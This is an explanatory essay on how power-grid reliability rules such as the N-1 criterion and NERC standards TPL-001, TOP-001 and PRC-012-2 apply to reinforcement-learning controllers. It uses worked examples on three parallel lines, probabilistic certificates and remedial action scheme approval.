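# Regulating learned controllers in critical infrastructure through reliability standards

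## Grid reliability rules and learned controllers: the background

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to the cities and factories that use it. The system operator, which runs the grid in real time, must follow reliability rules. The best known is the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the sudden loss of any single line, transformer or generator whose failure is credible. Power plants and other devices must also meet a grid code, the technical rules for connection, before they may join the network.

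Engineers wrote these rules for human operators and for automatic devices with settings that anyone can read. Since 2019, when the French system operator RTE launched a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network, researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program works out its own decision rule through trial and error, usually in a simulator. A learned controller is a control device or program that gets its decision rule from training. Its developers usually support it with statistics, such as the share of test cases in which the grid stayed within limits. The N-1 rule requires the grid to survive every credible loss, so surviving a large share of them is not enough to comply. Whether statistical evidence could ever satisfy such a rule depends on what the rule protects and on what the evidence means.

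### How a grid stays within its limits

Electric power spreads over every available path between generators and customers, so nobody can send the output of one power station to one town. When a line goes out of service, its flow shifts to the remaining lines. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the operator's two main ways of steering these flows. One is redispatch, in which some generators produce less and others more, and the producers want payment for it. The other is to change the shape of the network by switching lines or regrouping connections inside a substation. This costs almost nothing, but the operator has a huge number of combinations to consider.

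A line that carries too much power heats up and sags towards the ground, so every line has a thermal limit, or rating. Voltage must stay within a band because the system can collapse if it falls too low, and current arcs across the insulation if it rises too high. Stability limits guard against problems that develop faster, within milliseconds to minutes. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), divides these limits into voltage stability, which concerns an uncontrolled fall in voltage after a loss, and angle stability, which concerns generators that fall out of step with one another. Generation must also match demand at every moment, or the frequency drifts from its standard value (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe).

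### Three lines and one failure

Engineers call the sudden loss of a piece of equipment a contingency. Suppose that three identical parallel lines connect a region full of generators to a city. Each line is rated at 100 MW and carries 70 MW, for a total of 210 MW. If lightning disables one line, the other two must carry 105 MW each, 5 per cent above their rating. If one of those then overheats and disconnects, the last line must carry all 210 MW. The local fault has then become a cascade, in which each failure overloads the equipment that remains.

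The grid in this example breaks the N-1 rule even though nothing has failed. To comply, the operator must reduce the flow to 200 MW in advance, for instance by cutting 10 MW of generation in the region and adding 10 MW in the city. In general, n equal lines, each rated R, may together carry at most (n − 1)R. Here that leaves a third of the 300 MW of line capacity idle every hour of the year to guard against a line failure that may happen once a year or less.

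After the first failure, the operator has at most 30 minutes under North American practice, according to the FERC primer, to return the system to normal limits and to a condition in which it could survive the next loss. With two lines left, the safe flow is 100 MW, so the operator has to halve the transfer.

The three-line example assumes a hard limit of 100 MW and no remedial action. Real rules relax both assumptions, which can change the answer for 210 MW. North American operators generally test the grid just after a loss against emergency ratings, which are higher than normal ratings but valid for a limited time. If each line could carry 110 MW for half an hour, 105 MW would pass. In the European Union, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) includes the effect of available remedial actions in its definition of a grid's "normal state". An operator that could quickly and reliably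 shed the extra 10 MW after the failure could therefore count the grid as normal at 210 MW. Otherwise the grid is in the "alert state", and it enters the "emergency state" once the line fails and a limit is exceeded.

For three equal lines, the test is a single division. On a real network, it takes a power-flow check, which is a full calculation of voltages and line loadings, for each contingency on the operator's list. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports that, on a public test network with 300 nodes, each check took about 12 milliseconds and checking the roughly 268 credible line outages took about 3 seconds. That is a short time for an operator checking one plan, but a controller comparing a hundred candidate actions would need about five minutes, and real grids are larger. Operators therefore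 screen contingencies with a quick linear approximation and run the full check only on those that look dangerous.

### Reinforcement learning on the same three lines

At each step a reinforcement learning program receives a *state*, a snapshot of the system. For the three lines this could be the three flows, the demand in the city and the output of the generators on each side. The program responds with an *action*, such as "shift 10 MW of generation to the city" or "do nothing", and the simulator returns the next state and a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The *policy* is the function that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of

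r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, usually a little below 1, sets the weight of later rewards. In Grid2Op, the open-source simulator that RTE supplies for its competition, a step lasts five minutes.

Because the objective is an expected value, the best policy can be one that breaks the N-1 rule at every step. Suppose that shifting 10 MW costs €60 per megawatt-hour, or €50 for a five-minute step. Suppose also that one of the three lines fails once in 100,000 steps, or about once a year, and that the designer has set a penalty of €1 million for the overload that follows. Leaving the flow at 210 MW then has an expected cost of €10 per step, against €50 for reducing it, so the best policy leaves it there. Reducing the flow becomes the better choice only if the penalty exceeds €5 million. Penalising every failed N-1 check directly helps, but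 the objective is still an average, so small gains in common states can outweigh a violation in a rare one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that standard algorithms of this kind give no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions, especially under rare disturbances.

Reading the trained policy does not settle the question either. A conventional protective device might have the setting "disconnect above 100 MW", which an engineer can look up and compare with the line's rating. Most grid policies, however, are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights. Even a toy network for the three lines, with six measurements as inputs, two layers of 64 units and three possible actions, has 4,803 adjustable numbers, none of which is the 200 MW threshold. Testing shows what the policy does only at the points tested,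 and six measurements with a hundred levels each give a trillion possible points.

Any test result also depends on where the test cases came from. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a controller was trained or tested and those in which it operates. A policy trained with three working lines may have to run through a summer with one out for maintenance, or a new data centre may raise the city's demand above any level in the simulator. The controller can also cause the shift by moving the grid into states that human operators used to avoid.

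Manoharan measured an instance of this on the 300-node network under heavy load, comparing a dispatch method that stood in for the historical operator with one that minimised cost and ignored contingencies. With identical demand, the share of contingencies that led to an overload rose from 30 per cent under the first method to 61 per cent under the second. A screening threshold calibrated on the historical data was meant to limit violations to 15 per cent of the contingencies it skipped, but under the cost-minimiser the figure was 16.6 per cent. The breach was small, and the new controller was an optimisation program that involved no training. But the same mechanism applies to any controller that behaves differently from its predecessor, and people install learned controllers because they behave differently.

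### Advising, acting from the control room, acting inside a plant

How much all this matters depends on what the controller is allowed to do. In the mildest case it only gives advice. It might propose shifting 10 MW, for example, and a person in the control room accepts or declines. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the system operator for most of Texas, describes using machine learning to make real-time recommendations of this kind. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) discusses GridOptions, one of the first AI-based tools in a transmission control room, which offers operators several plans for managing congestion up to a day ahead. The operator can run the usual N-1 check on any proposal before carrying it out. The remaining danger is that people come to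 accept proposals by habit, and GridOptions presents the arguments for and against each plan partly to prevent that.

A program running in closed loop from a control room sends its instructions to generators or switches without anyone approving each one. Automatic generation control has long adjusted power stations from a central location to hold the frequency, but a decision rule learned through training would be new. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a mode of full AI control in which operators direct "black-box" functions and take over after a fault. On the three lines, if the program has let the flow drift to 210 MW, the overload appears the moment a line fails, before anyone can take over, so the N-1 check has to come before the program acts.

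Controllers inside a plant act too fast for human approval. A governor, the device that regulates a turbine's speed, responds to a frequency change in a fraction of a second. Inverters, the power electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, are also too fast for an operator to approve each action. Such a controller typically works from local measurements and has no information about the three lines, so the evidence about it concerns its own response to a dip in voltage or frequency, which grid codes cover. These controllers can still affect N-1 security if many plants respond in the same way. The FERC primer warns that a single fault can knock out many inverter-based plants at once because of how their controls work. If a thousand plants ran copies of one learned policy, a flaw in it could cause the loss of one line to knock them all out.

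### Two kinds of guarantee

A deterministic guarantee is a proof that a property holds in every case that a stated model covers. For the three lines, the proof is short. If the total flow is F and one line fails, each surviving line carries F/2, which is within its 100 MW rating whenever F ≤ 200 MW. No single line failure therefore causes an overload at any flow up to 200 MW. The proof covers infinitely many flows without testing any of them, but it assumes that the lines share the load equally and that their ratings are correct. If hot weather cuts each rating to 90 MW, the proof is still mathematically valid, but its model no longer matches the grid.

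A probabilistic certificate states that the rate of violations is at most a budget α, with confidence 1 − δ. If R is the true rate, the certificate promises that

Pr(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The budget α is the share of violations allowed even when the certificate is correct. The risk that the certificate is wrong because its random sample happened to look too good is δ. If a developer repeated the process many times with fresh samples, at most a share δ of the attempts would produce a false certificate. More testing can reduce δ, but it does not change the share of violations allowed under α.

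Manoharan explains that with α = 0.05 and 1 − δ = 0.95, at most 5 per cent of the contingencies that a screening tool marks as safe to skip would cause a thermal overload, and that this statement is correct at least 95 per cent of the time. Up to 50 out of 1,000 such contingencies could therefore overload a line, but the N-1 rule permits none, and the certificate does not identify which ones they are. Manoharan accepts this and says the method does not replace deterministic verification where policy requires a check of every credible contingency.

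The meaning of the rate also depends on what it measures. In Manoharan's certificate, it is a share of the contingencies on a list, each weighted equally. Some power lines fail far more often than others, so 5 per cent of the list is not a 5 per cent chance of trouble. Another certificate might use a share of decisions. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, and with α = 0.05 more than 5,000 of them could break a limit. Limiting that to about one a year would require an α near 0.00001.

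### Who writes and enforces the rules

In the United States, Congress made reliability standards mandatory in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, develops them. One standard, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, requires planners to simulate listed contingencies. As the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) explained in 2023, industry groups vote on each draft, and FERC then approves or rejects it. FERC can order NERC to develop a standard on a given subject but cannot write one itself. Six regional entities monitor compliance, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. Local distribution networks are left to the states, according to FERC's August 2026 description.

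European rules on the same subjects are law. According to the EU DSO Entity, which represents distribution companies, the EU's Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) first drafts framework guidelines for a network code. The associations of transmission and distribution operators then write a proposal, which ACER and the European Commission finalise as a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Much of the detail is in subordinate methods, which the system operators propose. ACER approves the pan-European methods and national regulators approve the regional ones, according to *Annex 1* from ENTSO-E, the transmission operators' association. National regulators also enforce the codes.

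Engineering bodies such as the IEEE, a professional association, and the International Electrotechnical Commission write much of the technical content for equipment. IEEE 1547 covers small generators and batteries on distribution networks, and IEEE 2800 covers large inverter-based plants on transmission grids. These standards are voluntary until a regulator, a law or a utility's connection agreement makes them binding, so the same inverter can be subject to different tests in neighboring states.

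## What the single-failure rule requires, and where a learned controller meets it

In North America, planners apply the N-1 rule to simulations of the grid up to ten years ahead, and control rooms apply it to the grid as it stands. The planners' standard is TPL-001, and the version in force, TPL-001-5.1, took effect on 1 July 2023. Its proposed successor, TPL-001-6, follows from a 2023 FERC order on inverter-based plants, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026). Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, listed 23 July 2026 as the end of its final ballot.

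### Eight categories of failure

Every year planners must assess the grid against a table of events that runs from P0, in which nothing fails, to P7. P1 and P2 cover single failures, and P3 through P7 combine two failures.

| Category | What fails | May planners shed other customers' load? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | No |
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer, shunt device or pole of a DC link | No, with a narrow exception |
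| P2 | A line section opens without a fault, or a fault strikes a busbar section or a circuit breaker | Open line section: as P1. Other faults: only at 300 kV and below, or at any voltage for a bus-tie breaker |
| P3 | A generator, then a second item after operators have adjusted the system | As P1 |
| P4 | A faulted item, plus a breaker that sticks | Only at 300 kV and below, or at any voltage for a bus-tie breaker |
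| P5 | A faulted item, plus a part of its protection that has no backup | Only at 300 kV and below |
| P6 | A line, transformer, shunt device or DC pole, then a second one after adjustments | Yes |
| P7 | Two circuits on the same towers, or both poles of a DC link | Yes |

A busbar is the conductor that joins circuits inside a substation, and a bus-tie breaker connects two busbars. Shunt devices, such as capacitor banks, support the voltage.

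In every category, the simulated grid must remain stable, without a cascade or a split into uncontrolled islands. Flows must stay within the applicable ratings, and voltages within the planner's limits. In categories P1 and above, NERC accepts the loss of customers supplied only by the failed equipment. The last column of the table covers any other customers whom planners would disconnect on purpose to protect the rest of the grid.

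The narrow exception for P1 lets planners in the United States disconnect up to 75 MW of such load. They must first hold open meetings and disclose where they would cut supply, how much, how often and for how long. Retail regulators must also not object if the plan relies on the cut in its first year and either the failure is above 300 kV or the cut is 25 MW or more. A plan to cut off 10 MW in the city whenever one of the three lines fails could qualify. A learned controller that chose which neighbourhood to disconnect would have trouble qualifying, because planners must name the place in advance.

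The extreme events listed beyond P7 include a wildfire, a successful cyberattack and the loss of every line in a corridor. Planners must simulate the worst of these events. If a simulation shows a cascade, they must evaluate ways to reduce its likelihood or effects, but they need not prevent it. The list also includes nuclear shutdowns caused by a problem common to plants of similar design. If a flaw in one learned policy disabled hundreds of plants together, the event would most resemble those shutdowns, so a grid could satisfy the single-failure rule and still be exposed to such a flaw.

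The table sets strict requirements for the failures planners must study, but much looser ones for the conditions in which those failures happen. For the near term, the core steady-state studies cover peak load for two different years and off-peak load for one, plus cases in which planners vary an assumption such as the load forecast. Planners may simulate only the events they expect to be most severe, if they record why. A companion standard on extreme heat and cold, TPL-008-1, adds more weather conditions. According to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Project 2023-07 Notes* (2025), planners have until April 2029 to meet most of its requirements.

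Studying so few conditions is reasonable for ordinary equipment, since a line that survives the summer peak will usually survive a mild afternoon. But a neural network can pass at both extremes and still fail under conditions between them.

### How the studies treat automatic controls

To simulate the loss of a line, a planner has to know what the grid's automatic equipment will do next. TPL-001 requires planners to remove from the model everything that protection systems and other automatic controls would disconnect "without operator intervention". They must also simulate the expected operation of devices that regulate voltages and flows, such as tap-changing transformers and the controls on DC links. The list of devices is not exhaustive, so a learned controller that influenced the study area would also belong in the model, although the standard contains no reference to machine learning.

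A planner can determine a tap changer's expected operation from its settings, but generally has to run a trained policy on the simulated grid to see what it does.

If a simulation shows that the grid does not meet the table's requirements, planners must write a corrective action plan. The permitted remedies include new lines, operating procedures, remedial action schemes (which automatically take actions such as tripping generation when set conditions arise) and "new technologies". A planner could propose a learned controller as a new technology, but would still have to show that the grid meets the requirements with the controller in place.

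Planners may reuse an old study for up to five years, or longer with a technical rationale, as long as the system has not materially changed. Retraining can alter a policy's response to every event in the table. A company that retrained its controller each month would probably have to repeat the relevant studies each time, or document why the change was immaterial.

### Operating limits and the half-hourly assessment

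Control rooms work with system operating limits, which are the ratings, voltage bands and stability limits that apply at the time. Breaching some of these, called interconnection reliability operating limits (IROLs), could lead to instability or a cascade. NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, TOP-001-6, requires each transmission operator to ensure that a real-time assessment is done at least once every 30 minutes. The assessment covers the grid as it is and as it would be after a contingency. IRO-008 requires the same of reliability coordinators, which oversee transmission operators across a wider area. When an assessment reveals a breach, the transmission operator must start its plan to end the breach. The operator may not exceed an IROL for longer than a set time, which NERC's glossary caps at 30 minutes.

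This last requirement limits how long a breach lasts, which a violation rate does not measure. Suppose a learned controller breaches an IROL in 5 per cent of its five-minute steps, or 5,256 steps a year. If the bad steps occur singly, no breach comes near 30 minutes, although the control room has to respond to each one. If they come in runs of seven, each breach lasts 35 minutes, and the controller violates the standard about 750 times a year. A certificate with α = 0.05 could be correct in both cases.

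NERC's *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017) describes the usual tools. A state estimator uses measurements to estimate voltages across the network, and a contingency analysis program simulates the loss of equipment from there. NERC does not prescribe a method, so an operator may instead compare flows with limits from earlier studies if it keeps those limits up to date.

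It is less clear whether software could do the whole assessment. *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), from the regional entity ReliabilityFirst, describes it as a "(human) assessment" of what the programs provide. That document is advisory, and the glossary definition requires only "an evaluation". But according to NERC's guidance, the assessment's main purpose is to keep control-room staff aware of the state of the grid, which favours ReliabilityFirst's reading.

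In the European Union, Articles 33 to 35 of Regulation 2017/1485 require each system operator to list ordinary contingencies, along with exceptional ones if their impact would be high or the weather has made them much more likely. The operator must simulate every contingency on the list, and Article 19 requires a fresh analysis at least every 15 minutes. If the operator might be unable to take remedial action in time after a failure, it must act before the failure. Article 35 suspends the N-1 duty during switching sequences and while the operator prepares and activates remedial actions. It also waives the duty where the consequences would stay local, unless the member state decides otherwise. The switching exemption could become awkward with a learned controller that regroups substations all day, since the grid might spend much of its time in a switching sequence.

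Under both sets of rules, compliance depends mainly on the state of the grid. TPL-001 counts redispatch and network switching as valid adjustments if operators can complete them within the time for which the ratings hold. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to maintain reliability "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions" but does not regulate how the operator chooses them. An operator who cuts the flow on the three lines from 210 to 200 MW has dealt with the overload, whether the figure came from an optimisation program, a neural network or a guess.

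### One proposal through a full sweep

A learned controller can therefore propose actions while a conventional check tests whether they comply. Suppose the three lines carry 190 MW in total. To cut fuel costs, the controller proposes to raise generation in the region by 15 MW and lower it in the city by the same amount. A full N-1 sweep of that proposal runs as follows.

1. The state estimator supplies the starting point, with about 63 MW on each line.
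2. The checking program copies this state and applies the proposal to the copy. The total rises to 205 MW, or 68.3 MW per line, which is well within the 100 MW rating.
3. The program removes the first line from the copy and solves the power flow. The other two lines carry 102.5 MW each and exceed their rating. It restores the line and repeats the calculation for the second and the third, with the same result.
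4. The program removes the generators one at a time. If the city's largest unit produces 40 MW and generators in the region make up the loss, the lines carry 245 MW, or 81.7 MW each, and the case passes. Losing a unit in the region lowers the flow, so that passes too.
5. Because three cases failed, the program rejects the proposal. It then tries a shift of 10 MW, which leaves exactly 100 MW on each surviving line, and this version passes.

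The program never examines the policy's weights or its training record. The policy needs no certificate for the thermal limits in the sweep, because a bad proposal only wastes the time it takes to reject it.

The grid can still be unsafe after the program rejects a proposal. If the lines already carry 200 MW and the city's demand is about to rise by 10 MW, doing nothing leads to 210 MW, which fails the check. The program therefore has to check doing nothing as it would any other option. If every option fails, it needs a fallback, such as a conventional redispatch program or the control-room staff.

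It also needs a rule for when the checking tools are not working. Under NERC's guidance, human operators can then rely on the reliability coordinator's tools or run offline studies and log the results every half hour. A controller with a five-minute step makes six decisions in that time, so it has to stop unless the substitute check also runs every five minutes.

### What the sweep leaves out

A power-flow check compares the steady states before and after a failure but does not cover the seconds in between. TPL-001 requires separate simulations of those seconds. After a P1 event, no generator may fall out of step with the others, and oscillations must die down at an acceptable rate. WECC's *Transmission System Planning Performance*, which contains the default criteria for western North America, sets numerical limits on voltage. After a single-line-to-ground fault, once the voltage has recovered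 past 80 per cent of its pre-fault value, it may not stay below 70 per cent for more than half a second or below 80 per cent for more than two seconds. An action could therefore pass the power-flow check with an acceptable final voltage but violate these limits before the voltage settles.

A sweep that looks only at line loadings also misses voltage problems in the final state. WECC requires voltages after a failure to lie between 90 and 110 per cent of nominal, and it limits the change at points that serve customers to 8 per cent after a P1 event. In one of its examples, the voltage starts at 105 per cent and ends at 92. The final voltage is acceptable but the drop is too large, so the checker has to keep the voltages from before and after the failure.

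Voltage collapse is harder to detect, because it can occur just beyond an operating state that passes the test. The grid needs reactive power to hold up its voltage, and power lines consume it in proportion to the square of the current. When one of three equal lines fails, the current in each remaining line rises by half and its consumption by a factor of 2.25, so the total for the corridor also rises by half. If nearby equipment cannot supply the extra reactive power, the voltage falls, the current rises to deliver the same power, and consumption rises again. The power flow may have a solution at 200 MW and none at 205 MW, so a sweep at 200 MW would not reveal the problem. WECC therefore requires planners to show a margin of reactive power at 105 per cent of the transfer for any P1 event, which for a transfer of 200 MW means testing 210 MW.

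Errors in the model affect every case in the sweep. Suppose the third line's impedance, its opposition to the flow of current, is 20 per cent higher than the model shows. After the first line fails at a total of 200 MW, the program calculates 100 MW on each survivor, but the second line actually carries 109 MW and the third 91 MW. NERC has standards for the supply and validation of model data, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) described its request for approval of new versions, MOD-032-2 and MOD-033-3. Better data would help human operators too, but a learned controller needs it more, because a policy trained to find the cheapest action that the checker will accept tends to settle at the checker's limits, where a small error in the model is enough to cause an overload.

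The sweep also describes only one instant. If the flow is growing by 2 MW a minute, a state that just passes at 200 MW fails almost at once. The operator can run the sweep on a forecast for the end of the step, or leave a margin of 10 MW for a five-minute step. If the check ran only every half hour, the margin would have to be 60 MW, more than most of the savings a controller could offer. Operators can add all these tests to the sweep, but dynamic simulations take far longer than power-flow checks, so a controller that acts every few minutes would often depend on stability limits that engineers had calculated in advance.

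### When the policy acts after the outage

In the arrangement above, the policy chooses an action before any failure, and the sweep tests the result. The checker can ignore how the policy works because the policy plays no part in what happens after a failure. But if the grid relies on the policy to respond to the failure, the checker has to consider how the policy works.

Suppose the operator wants to run the three lines at a total of 210 MW and relies on the half-hour emergency rating of 110 MW to cover the 105 MW that each remaining line would carry after a failure. The policy is supposed to bring the total down to 200 MW within that half hour, so its response is one of the automatic actions that TPL-001 requires planners to simulate. For each outage, the planner removes the line, solves the power flow, feeds the resulting measurements to the policy, applies the action it returns and solves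 again. Half an hour contains six five-minute steps, so each outage takes seven power-flow solutions and the three lines take 21, compared with three in the simple sweep.

Suppose the policy shifts 10 MW in the right direction after the loss of the first or second line. But its training simulator rarely disconnected the third line, and when that line fails, the policy shifts 5 MW in the wrong direction at every step. The flow on each surviving line rises from 105 to 107.5 to 110 to 112.5 MW, which exceeds even the emergency rating. The plan fails because of this one outage, even though the policy handles the other two.

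Correcting the third case would show that the controller meets the rule only for a starting flow of 210 MW. With a fixed rule such as "after a line failure, remove whatever exceeds 200 MW", an engineer can reason about all starting flows at once. If the starting flow is at most 220 MW, the surviving lines carry no more than 110 MW each, and the fixed rule then limits each to 100 MW. An engineer cannot reason this way about a neural network without a mathematical proof about the network itself.

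The simulation is also useful only if the policy in service behaves like the one in the study. Many reinforcement learning algorithms produce policies that sample actions from learned probabilities, so the developer has to replace the sampling with a deterministic choice. Some policies store information from earlier steps, so their response to a fault depends on the hours before it. The planner needs a copy of the policy that runs inside the simulation software, and that copy would go out of date if the policy kept learning in service.

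The operator could also run a sweep on each corrective action after the failure, which would block the harmful shifts of 5 MW. But this would not ensure that the policy finds a good action within the half hour, as the plan requires. A more dependable design stores a tested remedy for each outage, such as "shift 10 MW to the city". The policy can search for a cheaper remedy, but if it has found nothing acceptable after ten minutes, the stored one takes effect. Planners can then base their study on the stored remedy, provided they also simulate what the policy might do in the first ten minutes or prevent it from acting until then. The simplest choice is to run at 200 MW before any failure, which reduces transfer by 10 MW, and switch the policy off as soon as a line fails.

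A response that runs without human approval also has to count as automatic under the applicable criteria. By default, WECC lets planners include only automatic actions when they calculate the voltage change after a failure. It generally takes "automatic" to mean "a programmed response not manually initiated". That definition appears to cover a trained policy running in closed loop, since the policy is a program and nobody starts it by hand, but it excludes a tool that waits for an operator's approval.

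### Whether software can be an operator or give an instruction

NERC's glossary defines a System Operator as an "individual at a Control Center" who "operates or directs the operation of the Bulk Electric System" in real time. The organisation that runs the grid is called a Transmission Operator, a Balancing Authority or a Reliability Coordinator. A program can operate equipment, but it is not an individual in any ordinary sense of the word. PER-003, the standard on staff credentials, also requires transmission operators to fill their real-time operating positions with people who hold NERC certificates, so a company could not leave such a position empty on the ground that software now did the work.

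The glossary defines an Operating Instruction as "a command by operating personnel responsible for the Real-time operation" of the grid to change or preserve the state of some part of it. Software is not personnel, so a signal that a learned controller sends on its own is not an Operating Instruction. The definition also excludes discussion of options and alternatives, so an advisory tool's output is not an Operating Instruction until a person turns it into a command.

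TOP-001 requires generator operators and distribution companies to obey Operating Instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. That duty does not apply if a learned controller sends another company's power station a command to reduce output by 10 MW, because a person did not issue it. Plants follow automatic generation control signals under contracts and market rules instead. A learned controller for redispatch would need similar agreements, or a person to issue each command.

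A transmission operator may maintain reliability through "its own actions", which include opening its own circuit breakers. Switching its own network does not require another company to obey it, so the definition of an instruction does not apply. On this reading, a controller that changes the layout of the operator's own network faces a lower legal barrier than one that redispatches other companies' generators, even though a bad switching action can overload a line just as quickly. The transmission operator is responsible for the result in either case.

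A person can turn a controller's proposals into Operating Instructions by approving them. At one proposal every five minutes, that means 144 approvals in a twelve-hour shift. The definition of an Operating Instruction doesn't specify how much thought a person must give a command, so approving proposals out of habit would probably satisfy the wording.

TOP-001 also requires a transmission operator to give its System Operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control equipment and of monitoring and assessment tools. If a learned controller counts as control equipment, which is the natural reading, its developers could not take it out of service for retraining without approval from the System Operators on shift.

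## Approval of automatic corrective schemes

NERC already has an approval process for remedial action schemes, which automatically correct problems on the grid. An example is a scheme that disconnects 100 MW of customers in the city whenever two of the three lines open at once. Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* lists 552 schemes in North America as of about 2016, just over half of them in the West. This process is the closest existing equivalent to an approval route for a learned controller that acts on the bulk grid by itself.

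### What counts as a remedial action scheme

NERC's glossary defines the term as "a scheme designed to detect predetermined System conditions and automatically take corrective actions". The purposes include keeping the grid stable, holding voltages and flows within limits, and meeting reliability standards. An earlier definition was so broad that it could have taken in ordinary voltage regulators, according to NERC's *"Remedial Action Scheme" Definition Development* (2014), so the drafters added fourteen exclusions:

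- Seven concern protection: relays that isolate faults, relays for generators that fall out of step, automatic reclosing of lines, protection of a single item from damage, switching off a line left open at one end, protection for areas cut off from the main grid, and relays that directly detect certain harmful oscillations.
- Five concern routine regulation: local control of devices such as tap changers, two kinds of remote switching of voltage-support equipment, damping of oscillations through DC links and similar devices, and generator controls such as governors and automatic generation control.
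- One covers load shedding by separate relays that respond to low frequency or voltage.
- One covers automatic sequences that only a System Operator can start.

Many plausible uses of machine learning, including a learned governor, therefore fall outside the definition. Whether load shedding does depends on whether it is controlled centrally or locally. A policy that runs in a control centre and disconnects customers when voltage falls is a remedial action scheme, and NERC considers the hardware irrelevant. If the owner copied the same policy into separate relays, each reading its own local voltage, the load-shedding exclusion would probably apply.

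Sequences started by a System Operator are excluded because the operator can carry out the steps by hand if the automation fails. That reasoning is weaker for a learned program, which might complete the wrong sequence before anyone noticed.

Whether a trained policy detects "predetermined" conditions is debatable. Such conditions can span a continuous range of inputs. One example in the notes to NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (PRC-012-2) is a scheme that arms when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW. A deterministic policy with fixed weights also responds to the same inputs in the same way every time, so training determines in advance when it will act. But no engineer has written those conditions down. In explaining one of the exclusions, NERC also contrasted remedial schemes with controls "for general application to all System conditions", a phrase that fairly describes a policy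 that adjusts the grid every five minutes.

A controller that doesn't meet the definition of a remedial action scheme can still be used without going through this review. Henneberg and Erwin point out that a scheme does not meet the definition merely because no exclusion covers it. A learned controller that switches lines all day might therefore enter service with less outside scrutiny than a scheme that acts once in ten years.

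A developer who wants the review can add a fixed trigger that runs before the policy. The trigger detects the predetermined condition, and the policy only selects the response.

### A hypothetical learned load-shedding controller

Suppose the city uses 300 MW, of which 200 MW arrives over the three lines. Two of the lines share towers, and a storm takes out both lines. The third would carry 200 MW, twice its rating. For this kind of double failure, TPL-001 lets planners disconnect customers. The owner installs a neural network that can disconnect any combination of ten blocks of customers, each using 20 MW. A fixed trigger starts the neural network only when two lines are open and the third carries more than 100 MW.

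A conventional scheme would disconnect the same five blocks every time. The network takes flows, voltages and demand as inputs, so it could disconnect only three blocks when the lines had been carrying 160 MW, or choose the blocks that best support the voltage. PRC-012-2, in force since 1 January 2021, would apply to the network as follows.

| Requirement | Main duty | Result for the learned controller |
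|---|---|---|
| R1 | The owner files the design, logic and studies before service | Can comply |
| R2 and R3 | The reliability coordinator reviews the file within four months and must approve the scheme | Likely to block the network on its own |
| R4 | Planners evaluate the scheme at least every five years | Can pass, once someone settles what a "component" is |
| R5 | The owner analyses each operation, or failure to operate, within 120 days | "As designed" needs interpretation |
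| R6 and R7 | The owner plans a correction within six months of a reported deficiency and carries it out | Can comply, but slowly |
| R8 | The owner tests the scheme every six years, or every twelve if it has limited impact | Can pass, with little evidence about the policy |
| R9 | The coordinator updates a database of schemes every year | No difficulty |

### The file and the four-month review

The owner's file must describe the triggering conditions, the actions, the equipment and the testing process. It must also summarise the technical studies and give the "settings/parameters" that control the scheme. A developer can supply all of this. For the toy network in the background section, the parameters would be a list of 4,803 numbers. The list would meet the requirement as worded, but a reviewer could learn almost nothing from it.

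The coordinator then has to verify that the actions meet their objectives for every event and condition the scheme is intended to handle. Under the checklist, the coordinator also assesses whether the logic "appropriately correlates" outputs with inputs. NERC sets no pass rate for simulations, so a developer cannot show that a scheme is acceptable by citing the share that succeeded.

A coordinator would have good grounds to refuse a neural network submitted with test results alone. Conventional schemes are also tested on a finite set of simulations, and a developer could run far more of them for a network, but only the conventional scheme has a readable rule that covers the cases between those simulated.

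One remedy is to give the network so few inputs that reviewers can check every response. If it receives only the hour of the day and the flow, rounded up to one of ten bands, there are 240 possible input combinations. The owner can then print the network's decisions as a 240-row table and simulate each one. However, the network no longer receives voltages, and an engineer with a spreadsheet could do most of what it does.

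The reviewers may also lack expertise in machine learning. NERC's notes recommend a panel with specialists in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment, though the coordinator may invite others. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (Order No. 837, 2017) estimated the paperwork burden of this step at 16 hours of engineering time and four hours of record-keeping for each coordinator's response. Examining a neural network would probably take much longer.

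FERC approved PRC-012-2 in that order mainly because the standard replaced differing regional practices with one review before a scheme enters service, followed by regular evaluations and tests. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal transmission owner in the Northwest, objected that western reviews took two weeks and that the standard's four-month review period would delay its projects. FERC kept the four months to make the period consistent across the continent, and noted that a scheme's owner and the coordinator may agree on a different schedule.

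### Operating by mistake and failing to operate

The design must also withstand the malfunction of any one component. If a malfunction sets off the scheme when nothing is wrong, the grid must remain stable and within its limits, without a cascade. The learned controller can pass this test even if nobody understands its neural network, because it has only 1,024 possible combinations of blocks. At Manoharan's 12 milliseconds per power-flow check, planners could check all the combinations in about 12 seconds for each state of the grid, though they would still need to run dynamic simulations of the worst ones.

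If disconnecting all ten blocks pushed the voltage too high, the owner could add a separate relay to prevent more than six from being disconnected. Six blocks total 120 MW, which is still more than the 100 MW the scheme needs to remove.

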